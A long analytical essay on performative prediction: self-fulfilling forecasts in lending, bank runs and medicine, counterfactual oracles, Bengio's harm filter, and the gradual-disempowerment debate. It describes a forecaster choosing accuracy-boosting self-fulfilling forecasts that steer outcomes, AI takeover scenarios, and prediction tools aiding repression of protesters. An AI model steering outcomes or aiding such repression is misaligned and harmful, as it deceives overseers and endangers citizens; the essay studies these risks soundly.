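Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map $D(\theta)$, which gives the cases and outcomes that arise when people use the model with settings $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on case $z$, meaning how badly it predicts that case, its performative risk is

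$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The settings appear twice in this formula, so a model can lower its risk either by predicting the world better or by making the world easier to predict. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model meets a different standard, which is that no other model would do better on the data that this one produces:

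$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Developers often move towards stability without intending to, because they retrain their models on recent data:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Once a model is stable, retraining gives the same model back.

The paper uses a biased coin to show how stability and optimality differ. A visible feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the model forecasts heads with probability $\frac12+\theta X$, and heads comes up with probability $\frac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. The stable model has $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Suppose $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2. When $X=+1$, the chance of heads would be 70% if the forecast had no influence. The stable model forecasts 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time.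 The optimal model forecasts 83%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. It overstates the chance of heads because this makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which slightly outweighs the error from getting the odds wrong.

Retraining leads to a stable model if people do not respond too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

$$W_1(D(\theta),D(\theta'))\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2.$$

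Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining then converges to a single stable point if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma<1$, where $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss.

### A risk that the forecast doubles

Suppose a bank's program publishes a default risk of $p$ for a firm, and the bank raises the firm's interest rate in line with the forecast. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the firm's actual risk is $0.1+0.5p$. If the program publishes nothing, the bank charges its ordinary rate and the risk is 10%. The forecast is calibrated only if $p=0.1+0.5p$, which gives $p=0.2$. Of 1,000 such firms, 200 then default, as the program forecast, but only 100 would have defaulted if it had published nothing.

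Repeated retraining approaches 20% without anyone solving the equation. A version of the program trained on old records predicts 10%, and the default rate rises to 15%. The next version predicts 15%, which raises the rate to 17.5%, and each further round halves the remaining distance to 20%. With squared error as the loss, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so the condition for convergence is a sensitivity below 1, which the sensitivity of 0.5 in this example meets.

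A loop that converges can still do a lot of damage. If the response to the forecast is $b$ instead of 0.5, the default rate settles at $0.1/(1-b)$. With $b=0.8$, the default rate is 50%, five times what it would be without a forecast, even though the program is still perfectly calibrated.

### Stronger responses and several forecasters

Many institutions act on forecasts using a cutoff, so a tiny change in a forecast can cause a large change in the outcome. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools in Wisconsin, where students' likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra help. In an extreme version, students graduate only if they get help, and the school helps those whose forecast chance of graduating is 50% or less. If the model forecasts 100% for everyone, nobody gets help or graduates, so the retrained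 model forecasts 0%. Everyone then gets help and graduates, and the next model forecasts 100% again. Retraining on the latest data alternates between these two forecasts forever, and no single model is stable.

Farina and Perdomo show that developers can avoid this problem by running a "no-regret" algorithm, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, and then picking at random among the models it produced. After $T$ rounds, this mixture is stable to within $\text{Regret}_T/T$, where $\text{Regret}_T$ is the algorithm's total excess loss. This gap shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, however people respond. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is one such algorithm when the loss is strongly convex.

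The result also covers several forecasters whose predictions affect one another's data. Unlike an earlier guarantee, it does not require the square root of the sum of their squared values of $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ to be below 1. Four banks with a value of 0.5 each would not meet that requirement.

This makes runaway feedback less of a worry, but stability only means that the forecasts match the outcomes they help produce. In the school example, retraining on all past data makes the forecast alternate between the 50% cutoff and just above it. About half of the students therefore get no help and fail to graduate, whereas if the forecast stayed at 50%, every student would get help and graduate. Farina and Perdomo note that a stable model can even have the highest possible performative risk.

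### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose a public tool forecasts the chance that a certain bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 2%. If it is 30% or more, they rush to withdraw and the bank fails with probability 99%. Forecasts of 2% and 99% would both be accurate once published. Studying the bank's accounts more closely cannot determine which one to publish, because the accounts are the same in both cases.

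If nobody chooses the outcome, it depends on the first estimate. Suppose the supplier publishes an estimate of a bank's risk of failure and corrects it after seeing what happens to similar banks. A first estimate of 29% leads to 2%, while a first estimate of 31% leads to 99%. A small error in old data could therefore cause a sound bank to fail, and the tool's record would still look highly accurate.

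Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives a similar example in which investors read a forecast of a start-up's success. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true, though a small error in the 80% forecast would grow. Without a forecast, the company has a 40% chance of success. If the forecast starts at 40% and is repeatedly corrected, it falls to about 31%, then about 23%, and continues towards 10%. If it starts just above 80%, it rises to 90%.

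People consult forecasts because they want to act on them, so Heitzig worries less about the influence of forecasts than about the freedom to choose among several accurate ones. A capable system might learn to use that freedom. In the bank run, a forecast of a 2% chance of failure and a forecast of 99% would each be accurate if published. A forecaster with the goal of being accurate would prefer to publish 99%, because the outcome would then be slightly more certain and its expected squared error would be about 0.010 instead of 0.020.

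Bengio and colleagues take this choice away from the predictor. In their 2026 design, a released forecast $q$ should still be the predictor's answer after it accounts for the effect of releasing $q$. If several values pass this test, the software around the predictor picks one by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the value with the lowest predicted harm. This works well for the bank run, where almost everyone would choose 2%. It works less well for house prices, where forecasts of rising and falling prices might both come true, the first benefiting owners and the second benefiting buyers, so whoever writes the rule influences the price.

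Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities instead of one number. Readers may narrow the set in different ways before acting on it. The resulting probability must always stay inside the set, and each value in the set must result from at least one way of narrowing it. A smallest such set always exists, so reporting it leaves no choice to the system. For the start-up, the smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few isolated values up to 40%. It omits the two optimistic forecasts because repeatedly correcting a forecast that starts at 40% never reaches them. A more even-handed version includes all the self-fulfilling forecasts and runs from 10% to 90%.

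Heitzig acknowledges that someone must decide between the two versions. This is still an improvement, since people decide once, in public, before they know whom the decision will favour. But the even-handed range for the bank run would include both 2% and 99%, which gives depositors very little information and might frighten them into withdrawing their money.

### Accurate models that harm patients

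A medical prediction model's good accuracy can conceal the harm it causes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses as its main example a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients needless radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients who would benefit and continues to treat those who would not.

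This can look like success, as some illustrative numbers show. The hospital has 100 patients of each kind and used to treat them all.

| | Survival before the model | Model's forecast | Survival after the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's discrimination improves. Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to patients who survive than to patients who die. The usual measure is the chance that a random survivor had a higher forecast than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. This chance rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withdrawing treatment has widened the gap between the groups.

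Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this pattern is general in a simple setting with two groups of patients. Doctors in this setting used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold. If the treatment harms neither group and doctors reserve it for patients with good prospects, the model's discrimination (its ability to separate patients who will do well from those who won't) never gets worse after deployment, regardless of how well it performed on historical data. If doctors have also withdrawn treatment from a group that benefits from it, the model harms those patients even though its discrimination is no worse. In simulations, this harm appeared without extreme treatment effects.

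A hospital that judges a model by its accuracy might also withdraw one that saves lives. Suppose doctors use a model to find people at high risk of a heart attack and treat them successfully. Those people now have fewer heart attacks, so the model becomes worse at distinguishing people who will have one from those who won't.

Checking calibration reveals more. In the radiotherapy example, it would show that something had changed, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not improved any decision.

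The loan forecast of 20%, which doubles the number of defaults, is consistent with the theorem because it is calibrated only after the bank starts using it. It is wrong on the old records, where 10% of firms defaulted. A forecast of 10% would fit the old records but fail once the bank acted on it. Under the theorem, no forecast that changes outcomes can be calibrated both on the old records and after the bank starts using it.

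Retraining can hide this evidence. If the hospital retrains its model on the new records, the model forecasts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors still withhold radiotherapy, and 20% survive. The new model is calibrated for both last year's patients and next year's, because the records used to train it already reflect the harm. To find that harm, someone would need to look at the older records or treat some patients without the model.

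Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the second approach, ideally through a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They criticise American and European regulators for focusing mostly on predictive performance in their plans for monitoring medical AI. They also suggest models that predict what would happen under each treatment. A goal-free tool could do this. The answer "40% with radiotherapy and 20% without" would have prevented the mistake, which therefore came partly from the question the hospital chose.

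### Forecasting as if nobody would read it

One proposed solution is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes how to train such a "counterfactual oracle". The operators occasionally hide an answer from everyone, and the oracle learns only from those cases. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle then has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, because its reward doesn't depend on what happens after people read an answer. Some versions of the Scientist AI proposal use the same idea, asking the predictor to assume that its answer will have no effect.

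In the loan example, this method gives a forecast default rate of 10%. The bank adjusts its interest rate in response, and 15% of the firms default. The forecast is too low, but it causes only 50 extra defaults per 1,000 firms, compared with 100 for the calibrated forecast. The 2017 paper simulates a similar effect on company profits. Once people have seen the forecast, a company's profit is the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have earned and 60% of the forecast. If it would have earned $100 million, the counterfactual forecast is $100 million and the real profit is $130 million. The only forecast that comes true after publication is $175 million.

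Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because the people who asked the question are certain to read it. The error can be large. Suppose a weaker bank would fail with probability 35% if nobody published anything, and its depositors also withdraw their money when they see a figure of 30% or more. Publishing the accurate counterfactual forecast of 35% would start a run and make failure almost certain.

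For warnings, however, the counterfactual answer is often more useful. People who ask about future risks want to know what would happen if they did nothing, so that they can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that such predictions should ideally make themselves false. For example, if a town repairs its dam because of a forecast that the dam will probably burst, the forecast was useful even though it turned out wrong.

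The method is also harder to apply to a whole economy than to individual loans. A lender can price one loan in twenty without showing anyone the forecast, and those loans would also provide the kind of comparison that van Amsterdam and colleagues want. A finance ministry has only one economy and cannot hide a forecast from part of it. Even when one bank's forecast is hidden, the forecasts its rivals read still have an influence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a predictor that ignores its own influence altogether, and concludes that it is difficult even to define every channel of influence it should ignore and unclear whether ordinary training would produce such a predictor.

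Bengio and colleagues no longer depend on this assumption in their 2026 paper. They train the predictor to forecast the effects of releasing an answer, so in the loan example it would forecast 20% from the start. The bank would be better off with both figures, 10% at the ordinary interest rate and 20% if it sets the rate by the forecast, because it could then see that the higher rate was causing half of the defaults.

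### Withholding the forecast

Another solution is to withhold forecasts that would influence events too much. The safety filter in Bengio and colleagues' design withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold. If the harm is a firm's default, releasing the 20% forecast raises the log-odds by about 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it but a threshold of 1 would not. Publishing a 99% forecast of failure for the bank in the first example would raise the log-odds of failure by about 8.5, which any reasonable threshold would block.

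Withholding a forecast can also change what happens. If depositors know that the tool publishes reassuring forecasts and withholds alarming ones, a missing forecast will alarm them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their rule depends on withholding being the cautious option, and that cases where withholding carries its own risk need separate analysis. A regulator could prevent this signal by banning published forecasts about any individual bank, but depositors would then lose useful information about the unsound ones.

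If the rule forbade all influence, it would block the warning about the dam as well as the forecast that starts a bank run, so someone has to decide which effects are harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm and the threshold to the system's designers, and they call how to define harm an important and very difficult question that they do not resolve. The definition depends heavily on who chooses it, and an honest predictor would apply whichever one it was given. A bank might count its own losses but not the extra interest its borrowers pay, and a government might regard a forecast of its own defeat as harmful.

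Outsiders also cannot easily check a rule about withholding forecasts, because they never see the forecasts it blocks. The operator could record these forecasts and publish them once they can no longer affect the outcome, which would at least show who benefited from the withholding.

### Steering as a side effect

Consequence invariance, which bars training from rewarding a predictor for the effects of its predictions, removes the predictor's incentive to steer outcomes. Suppose a supplier ignored this rule and kept whichever version of the loan program had the lowest squared error after banks had used it. For the firm whose risk is $0.1+0.5p$, the expected squared error is $0.1+0.3p$, which is lowest at $p=0$. For a weaker firm whose risk is $0.4+0.5p$, it is $0.4-0.3p$, which is lowest at $p=1$. The supplier would therefore keep a version that predicts certain failure for the weaker firm,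 because that prediction raises the firm's risk to 0.9, which makes its failure easier to predict.

| Forecast | Defaults, stronger firm | Defaults, weaker firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% |
| Calibrated | 20% | 80% |
| Chosen for accuracy after use | 10% | 90% |

Consequence invariance rules out the last row. For the weaker firm, this prevents only 10 of the 50 percentage points that forecasting can add to its risk. The other 40 come from a calibrated forecast and the bank's response to it. The stronger firm would do better with the forecaster that steers, but only by luck, because underestimating the firm's risk keeps its interest rate low. The proportions depend on the numbers in the example. But the rule applies only to training, so it cannot remove an effect that comes from what people do with a calibrated forecast.

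The rule also allows retraining on past loans, including defaults that the forecast helped cause. This feedback loop can raise the default rate from 10% to 20% without anyone breaking the rule.

A side effect is easier to reverse than deliberate steering. If the bank stops tying interest rates to the forecast, the default rate returns to 10%, and the predictor will not try to raise it another way. Competition might even bring this about, because a rival that lent to the same firms at the ordinary rate would see fewer defaults and win customers. But the rival would first have to suspect that the forecast was raising the default rate, and its own program, trained on the whole industry's records, would also estimate the risk at 20%. If firms default partly because other lenders refuse to deal with them, a single bank lending at the ordinary rate would still see many defaults, and lenders would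 have to change their practice together to find out how safe the firms could be.

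## Who holds power in the economy and the state

Lending software can raise default rates across an industry, but it earns nothing from the loans and owns none of the money. This weakens Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument that people lose influence mainly because AI takes over their work and wages.

Tools that only advise cannot hold economic power. A program can tell a plumber which pipe to replace, but the plumber still does the work and earns a wage. Payment for the program goes to the supplier's owners and staff, who are people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, acknowledges that such corporations would accumulate resources and might come to control much of the economy. A forecasting program does not have this legal form and would have no use for it.

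Human labour stays necessary, at least until firms connect the AI tools to machines that act. But the amount workers can demand for their labour can change.

### Pay when everyone has the same adviser

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model an economy with AI that can only give advice. Each person has a level of knowledge $z$ between 0 and 1, which is also the share of problems that person can solve alone. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, who spends a time $h$ on each question. One adviser can therefore support

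$$n(z)=\frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

workers of knowledge $z$. Before AI, the most knowledgeable people become advisers and the others do routine work. The economists then add AI with a fixed level of knowledge, $z_{AI}$.

They assume that computing power is plentiful compared with people's time. If the AI can only advise, some of that computing power stands idle, so its price falls to zero. A firm whose workers take the AI's advice solves a share $z_{AI}$ of its problems, and competition for workers forces it to pay out all of that output as wages:

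$$n(z)\,[z_{AI}-w]=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=z_{AI}.$$

The wage $w$ does not depend on $z$. Everyone who relies on the AI earns the same, however much or little they know.

The table gives the model's solution when knowledge is evenly spread, $h$ is one half, and the AI can solve 85% of problems. Someone who could solve every problem would earn a wage of 1 by working alone.

| | Before AI | AI that only advises | AI that can also work alone |
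|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

When AI can only give advice, about 73% of people rely on it and earn 0.85 each. Ide and Talamàs prove that the least knowledgeable people always do at least as well with advice-only AI as with AI that can also work alone. They also prove that if anyone uses advice-only AI, somebody else loses. Total output is higher when AI can also work alone, which gives firms one more reason to let it.

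Unlike in an economy without wages, workers here are paid well, but that doesn't mean they have bargaining power. When a lender took three years to train, the bank could not have replaced its six lenders in time if they had gone on strike. Once a novice with the program judges loans as well as they do, the bank can replace all six within a week. It needs lenders as much as ever, but a strike would work only if it included almost everyone who can read a number off a screen. Workers whose jobs require steady hands, a licence or physical presence keep more of their bargaining power.

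The high wages also depend on competition among suppliers. A single supplier could charge the least knowledgeable worker almost 0.49, the difference between 0.85 and 0.36, without losing the customer. Labour's share of income would then fall even though no AI earned anything. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, note that British wages stagnated between 1790 and 1830 while output per worker rose quickly. They attribute this to the weak bargaining power of the hand-weavers whom power looms displaced.

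### When human work is the bottleneck

Easily available AI advice can also make the remaining human work more valuable. If a research project needs 20 hours of analysis and 20 hours of laboratory work, and AI cuts the analysis to 2 hours, laboratory work rises from half of the project's hours to 91%. A laboratory that wants more results then needs more people to do that work.

There are signs of this in science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

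People who can run experiments should therefore be able to ask for more money, but they do not necessarily gain any say over which experiments to run. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that when reasoning is abundant, the problem becomes choosing what to pursue, and that this choice should reflect plausibility, cost and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. A forecasting tool can rank hypotheses by all three.

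Some scientists already use AI to help decide what to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring research directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, though they typically supplied the idea themselves when developing a specific question. They followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests. We can't tell from this how often they deferred to it, since a scientist may read an answer carefully and find nothing to query. But a laboratory could pay its technicians very well and still give them no say in what it tests.

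### What the jobs figures can tell us

Employment studies from 2026 do not show a general collapse in the need for human labour. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

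None of these results can distinguish the effects of AI tools from those of AI agents. One firm might no longer need a junior analyst after giving a senior analyst an advisory tool, while another might have an AI agent do the junior's work. Both cases would appear in the data as a young person not hired in an occupation exposed to AI.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI that only gives advice helps the least knowledgeable workers most, whereas basic AI that works alone hurts them, so the effect on these workers may show which kind of AI is responsible. Ide and Talamàs use this difference to explain why experiments with AI assistants tend to find the largest gains among weaker performers, while some other studies find that AI replaces less skilled workers. By that test, the gap for young workers looks more like the effect of AI that does routine work itself. This is weak evidence, because the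 model leaves out the possibility that a senior employee with a good tool has less work to give a junior.

### What a state needs from its citizens

States depend on their citizens much as the bank depended on its lenders. Kulveit and colleagues write that states need people to pay taxes, serve in the military, and work as officials, and need most people to obey the law willingly, without constant force. David Duvenaud, a co-author, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025), "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues think the schooling and legal rights encouraged by this dependence helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

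The forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that this argument assumes institutions already serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. The objection is fair, but even when institutions serve people badly, their dependence on those people can protect them. For example, a dictator who doesn't care about the public still needs people to run the prisons.

States that live on oil, which political scientists call rentier states, show what happens when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues write that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Irwin and colleagues give Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claim that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments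 share some of the oil wealth but allow citizens little political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison therefore supports concern about citizens' political influence more than concern about poverty, and it suggests that existing institutions matter a lot.

AI would have a similar effect if it moved national income from wages to profits. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of national output:

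$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and owners of capital receive 40% of income, the limit is 46% of output. If they receive 90%, the limit is under 10%, and a government would have to fund itself from something other than taxes on workers.

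Advisory tools would leave a country far from that point, because people would still do the work. If suppliers with little competition took another tenth of national income in fees, the limit would fall from 46% to 40%. Suppliers may also book their profits in low-tax countries, as Irwin and colleagues note of multinational technology companies. A country that buys most of its tools from abroad would then depend more on its own taxpayers.

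Irwin and colleagues propose that states collect a surcharge on AI use within their borders. Even this revenue would differ from oil money if the AI were only a tool, because it would end if citizens stopped working with the AI.

### Governing with fewer willing hands

Prediction is more dangerous to the other forms of dependence, as the table shows.

| What the state needs | What prediction and advice can do | What still takes people, or machines that act |
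|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Find evaders | The work that produces the income |
| Soldiers and police | Pick targets, locate opponents, identify officers likely to refuse orders | Arrests, patrols and fighting |
| Officials | Draft laws, interpret rules, recommend who gets benefits | Signing, paying and enforcing |
| Obedience | Forecast protests, detect offences | Punishing people or blocking the streets |

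A government might want to arrest the 100 organisers of a protest movement, who live among 100,000 households, with police who can search 50 homes a day. Searching at random, the police would need more than four years to find 80 of them. If a program ranks the households by how likely they are to include an organiser, and 80 organisers live in the first thousand, the police would need 20 days. More than 900 of those searches would still disturb people who had organised nothing, and the police could have known this in advance from a calibrated tool's estimates. The government would still need police officers, but it could manage with far fewer because the searches would take much less of their time.

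An AI tool that has no goals could also weaken the protection that comes from soldiers' and officers' freedom to refuse orders, even if no robots replace them. If one in ten would fire on a crowd, a force of 10,000 contains 1,000 who would. A commander who doesn't know which ones they are will find only about ten in a typical unit of 100. If the tool accurately forecasts who will obey, the commander could assemble ten full units of people who would fire.

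Because the tool has no goals of its own, a program that a government uses against protesters could also tell protesters which streets the police will leave unguarded, if they had access to it and to similar data. Governments usually hold more data on citizens than citizens hold on governments, so the government would probably have the advantage, but that depends on laws about access and secrecy rather than on the tool.

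War adds pressure to use such tools quickly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that failing to adopt superior AI may look irresponsible to a country's defence planners, and that faster and more opaque operations leave less room for real oversight. It also raises the question of whether military AI that controls dangerous weapons could allow for the kind of disobedience people are capable of. A government still needs willing people unless machines can act in their place. If the AI only recommends targets, a pilot can still refuse to strike one, but a pilot who cannot check the list has little reason to refuse any particular target.

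### Whoever writes the recommendation

Officials are the easiest group for advisory tools to bypass, because much of their work is making judgements on paper. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human discretion softens even rigid laws, as when a caseworker overlooks a late form. That discretion disappears if a tool's recommendation settles the case. Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI advice, though he thinks this may improve representation in the short run.

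*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that policy myopia, the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower, larger dangers, shifts power from governments to AI systems. In this account, AI systems amplify whatever attracts attention, governments use up their experts' time on one emergency after another, and human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive. Governments then delegate more to AI systems and lose the capacity to question the results. Representatives still vote, but they ratify recommendations, and the systems that produce those recommendations make the real decisions.

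Sahoo models a government's capacity $C$ to contest those recommendations as

$$C_{t+1}=C_t\,(1-\delta D_t-\alpha u_t).$$

$D$ is the share of decisions the government delegates, and $u$ is 1 in years when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets $\delta$ at 0.08 and $\alpha$ at 0.09, so a government that delegates everything loses 17% of its capacity each year. In the simulations, capacity falls past the point of no return after about 18 years. Formal procedures for contesting decisions delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term work delay it to about 38.

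These dates deserve little weight. The equation assumes that losses are irreversible, because it has no term for recovery and capacity can only fall or stay the same. In Battu's model of adaptive capacity, which includes rebuilding, an organisation can often recover. Sahoo's evidence for the value of $\alpha$ is also weak, since one of the works cited for rapid skill loss is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

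The account also relies on AI that selects information to capture attention, which a goal-free tool would not do. But a minister who worries only about this week's headlines can get the same result by asking an honest tool only about them.

The claim that authority moves to the source of the recommendations also applies to goal-free tools, but there the authority moves to the people who instruct the tool. Suppose a ministry has 40 possible employment policies, and a small unit asks the tool to rank them by their effect on unemployment next year, then sends the top three to the minister. Ranking them by their effect over ten years might have produced three different policies. The minister has full legal authority over a choice that the unit has mostly made already. The unit made that choice in a sentence that an official typed, which anyone could read if the ministry published it, whereas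 Sahoo describes the place where such decisions happen as beyond human understanding.

Sahoo also warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which a public register of objections makes delegation look accountable even though objections almost never succeed. This could happen even if the AI tool is completely honest. Publishing the share of objections that succeed would help expose it.

### Davidson's argument from ownership and office

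If power moves to the people who write the criteria and own the suppliers, then people as a whole have not lost it. This is Tom Davidson's central point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest critique of Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson, who has also written about how small groups could use AI to stage coups, argues that the convincing versions of the thesis either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in a few human hands.

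Even if human labour became worthless, people would still own land, companies and machines. If AI earned no wages, all income would go to owners of capital. If AI did earn wages, competition among copies could push them down to the cost of running the copies, and governments could tax whatever remained. Owners could also have capable AI invest for them. Since only a small fraction of people own much capital, Davidson expects wealth to become severely concentrated, but does not expect everyone to lose power.

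The political argument concerns the few countries and companies that lead in AI. Davidson estimates that dozens of people control them. These people have formal authority and strong selfish reasons to keep it, and if their AI is honest, it can warn them when they are about to lose it. Because the group is small and its members deal with one another repeatedly, they should be able to agree on limits. Davidson therefore finds it hard to see how competition alone would disempower the presidents of the United States and China.

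Davidson also denies that handing over decisions is a loss in itself. Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that good AI could give them more control over what happens to them, as a good lawyer does. Davidson guesses that outcomes in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

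Nearly all of this argument is stronger for goal-free tools, since they cannot own property, earn wages or want power. But it reassures only people who expect to be among the owners and officials. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the claim that humanity retains influence leaves open how that influence is distributed among people. The claim would be true even if a few thousand people held all of the influence.

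Davidson suggests a remedy for the economic part of the problem. The state could give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Households would then have their own income without relying on new redistribution each year.

### Do the replies work if the AI has no goals?

Jan Kulveit, Duvenaud and David Krueger, who co-wrote the original paper, replied to Davidson in the comments. Kulveit argued that income from capital is only as safe as the state that enforces property rights and collects taxes. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. Duvenaud answered that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a good answer for an economy without jobs, but it has much less force in an economy with advisory tools, where most people still have wages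 to fall back on.

Duvenaud also observed that the law barred most Americans and Canadians from investing in leading AI companies that were still private. Another commenter pointed out that such rules restrict AI at least as much as they restrict people. The rules would therefore concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, as Davidson predicts.

Kulveit replies that holding an office does not guarantee power. The British state, for example, taxes and governs in the name of a king who makes almost none of the decisions. Kulveit expects government AI to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. In Kulveit's view, either the AI will serve the state as a whole and people will end up rubber-stamping its decisions, or it will serve a particular leader and the country will have become a personal dictatorship.

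A goal-free tool does not fit either description, because it serves nobody in particular and answers whoever asks. Kulveit is right that an institution can drift away from what everyone in it wants, for instance when each official asks the tool how to meet a target that somebody else set years ago. But the king is a poor example of this. As one commenter objected, Charles I was executed and James II lost his throne in open conflicts with Parliament, which consisted of people. Duvenaud uses a similar example in the interview, the English aristocrats who owned nearly all the land before the Industrial Revolution but missed out on most of the new wealth, which went to other people. These examples show that owners and office-holders can lose power, but not that everyone can lose it at once.

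Krueger described leaders who accept bargains such as a century of wealth and power, after which their AI takes over and does what it wants. This scenario requires an AI with goals, so it does not apply to tools that have none. Krueger's other arguments do not depend on the AI's goals. Leaders may fail to cooperate because they cannot agree on how to divide the benefits, and those who sacrifice the long term for immediate strength pressure the rest to do the same.

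Competition is the best argument that everyone could lose control to an economy or a system of states that uses only tools. Suppose the leaders of two rival countries each use an AI tool to work out how to avoid falling behind, and the correct answer for both is to spend less on schools and more on weapons. Both leaders would prefer that neither country did this, but a country that refused alone would fall behind. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a commercial example in which company boards overrule their AI's strategy and their share prices fall because that strategy was better.

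Leaders in this position still hold every formal power but are deterred by what they would lose by using it. Together they could change course, so how much power they have depends on how hard it is to reach an agreement. Davidson may be right that a few dozen people can reach one. That reasoning is much less reassuring when applied to thousands of competing firms, or to citizens who have no part in the negotiations. With goal-free tools, a concentration of power looks considerably more likely than the disempowerment of everyone, but the people at the top might have less freedom than their positions formally give them.

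### A benefits agency over twenty years

A hypothetical example shows how these pressures could combine. A country's benefits agency employs 2,000 caseworkers, who decide 400,000 applications for disability benefits a year, or 200 each. In the first year, the agency gives them a program that forecasts whether an applicant will be able to work within twelve months. The caseworkers read the forecast along with the file before deciding. They can override the forecast by writing a short note, and an applicant who thinks it is wrong can argue with someone who has the authority to ignore it.

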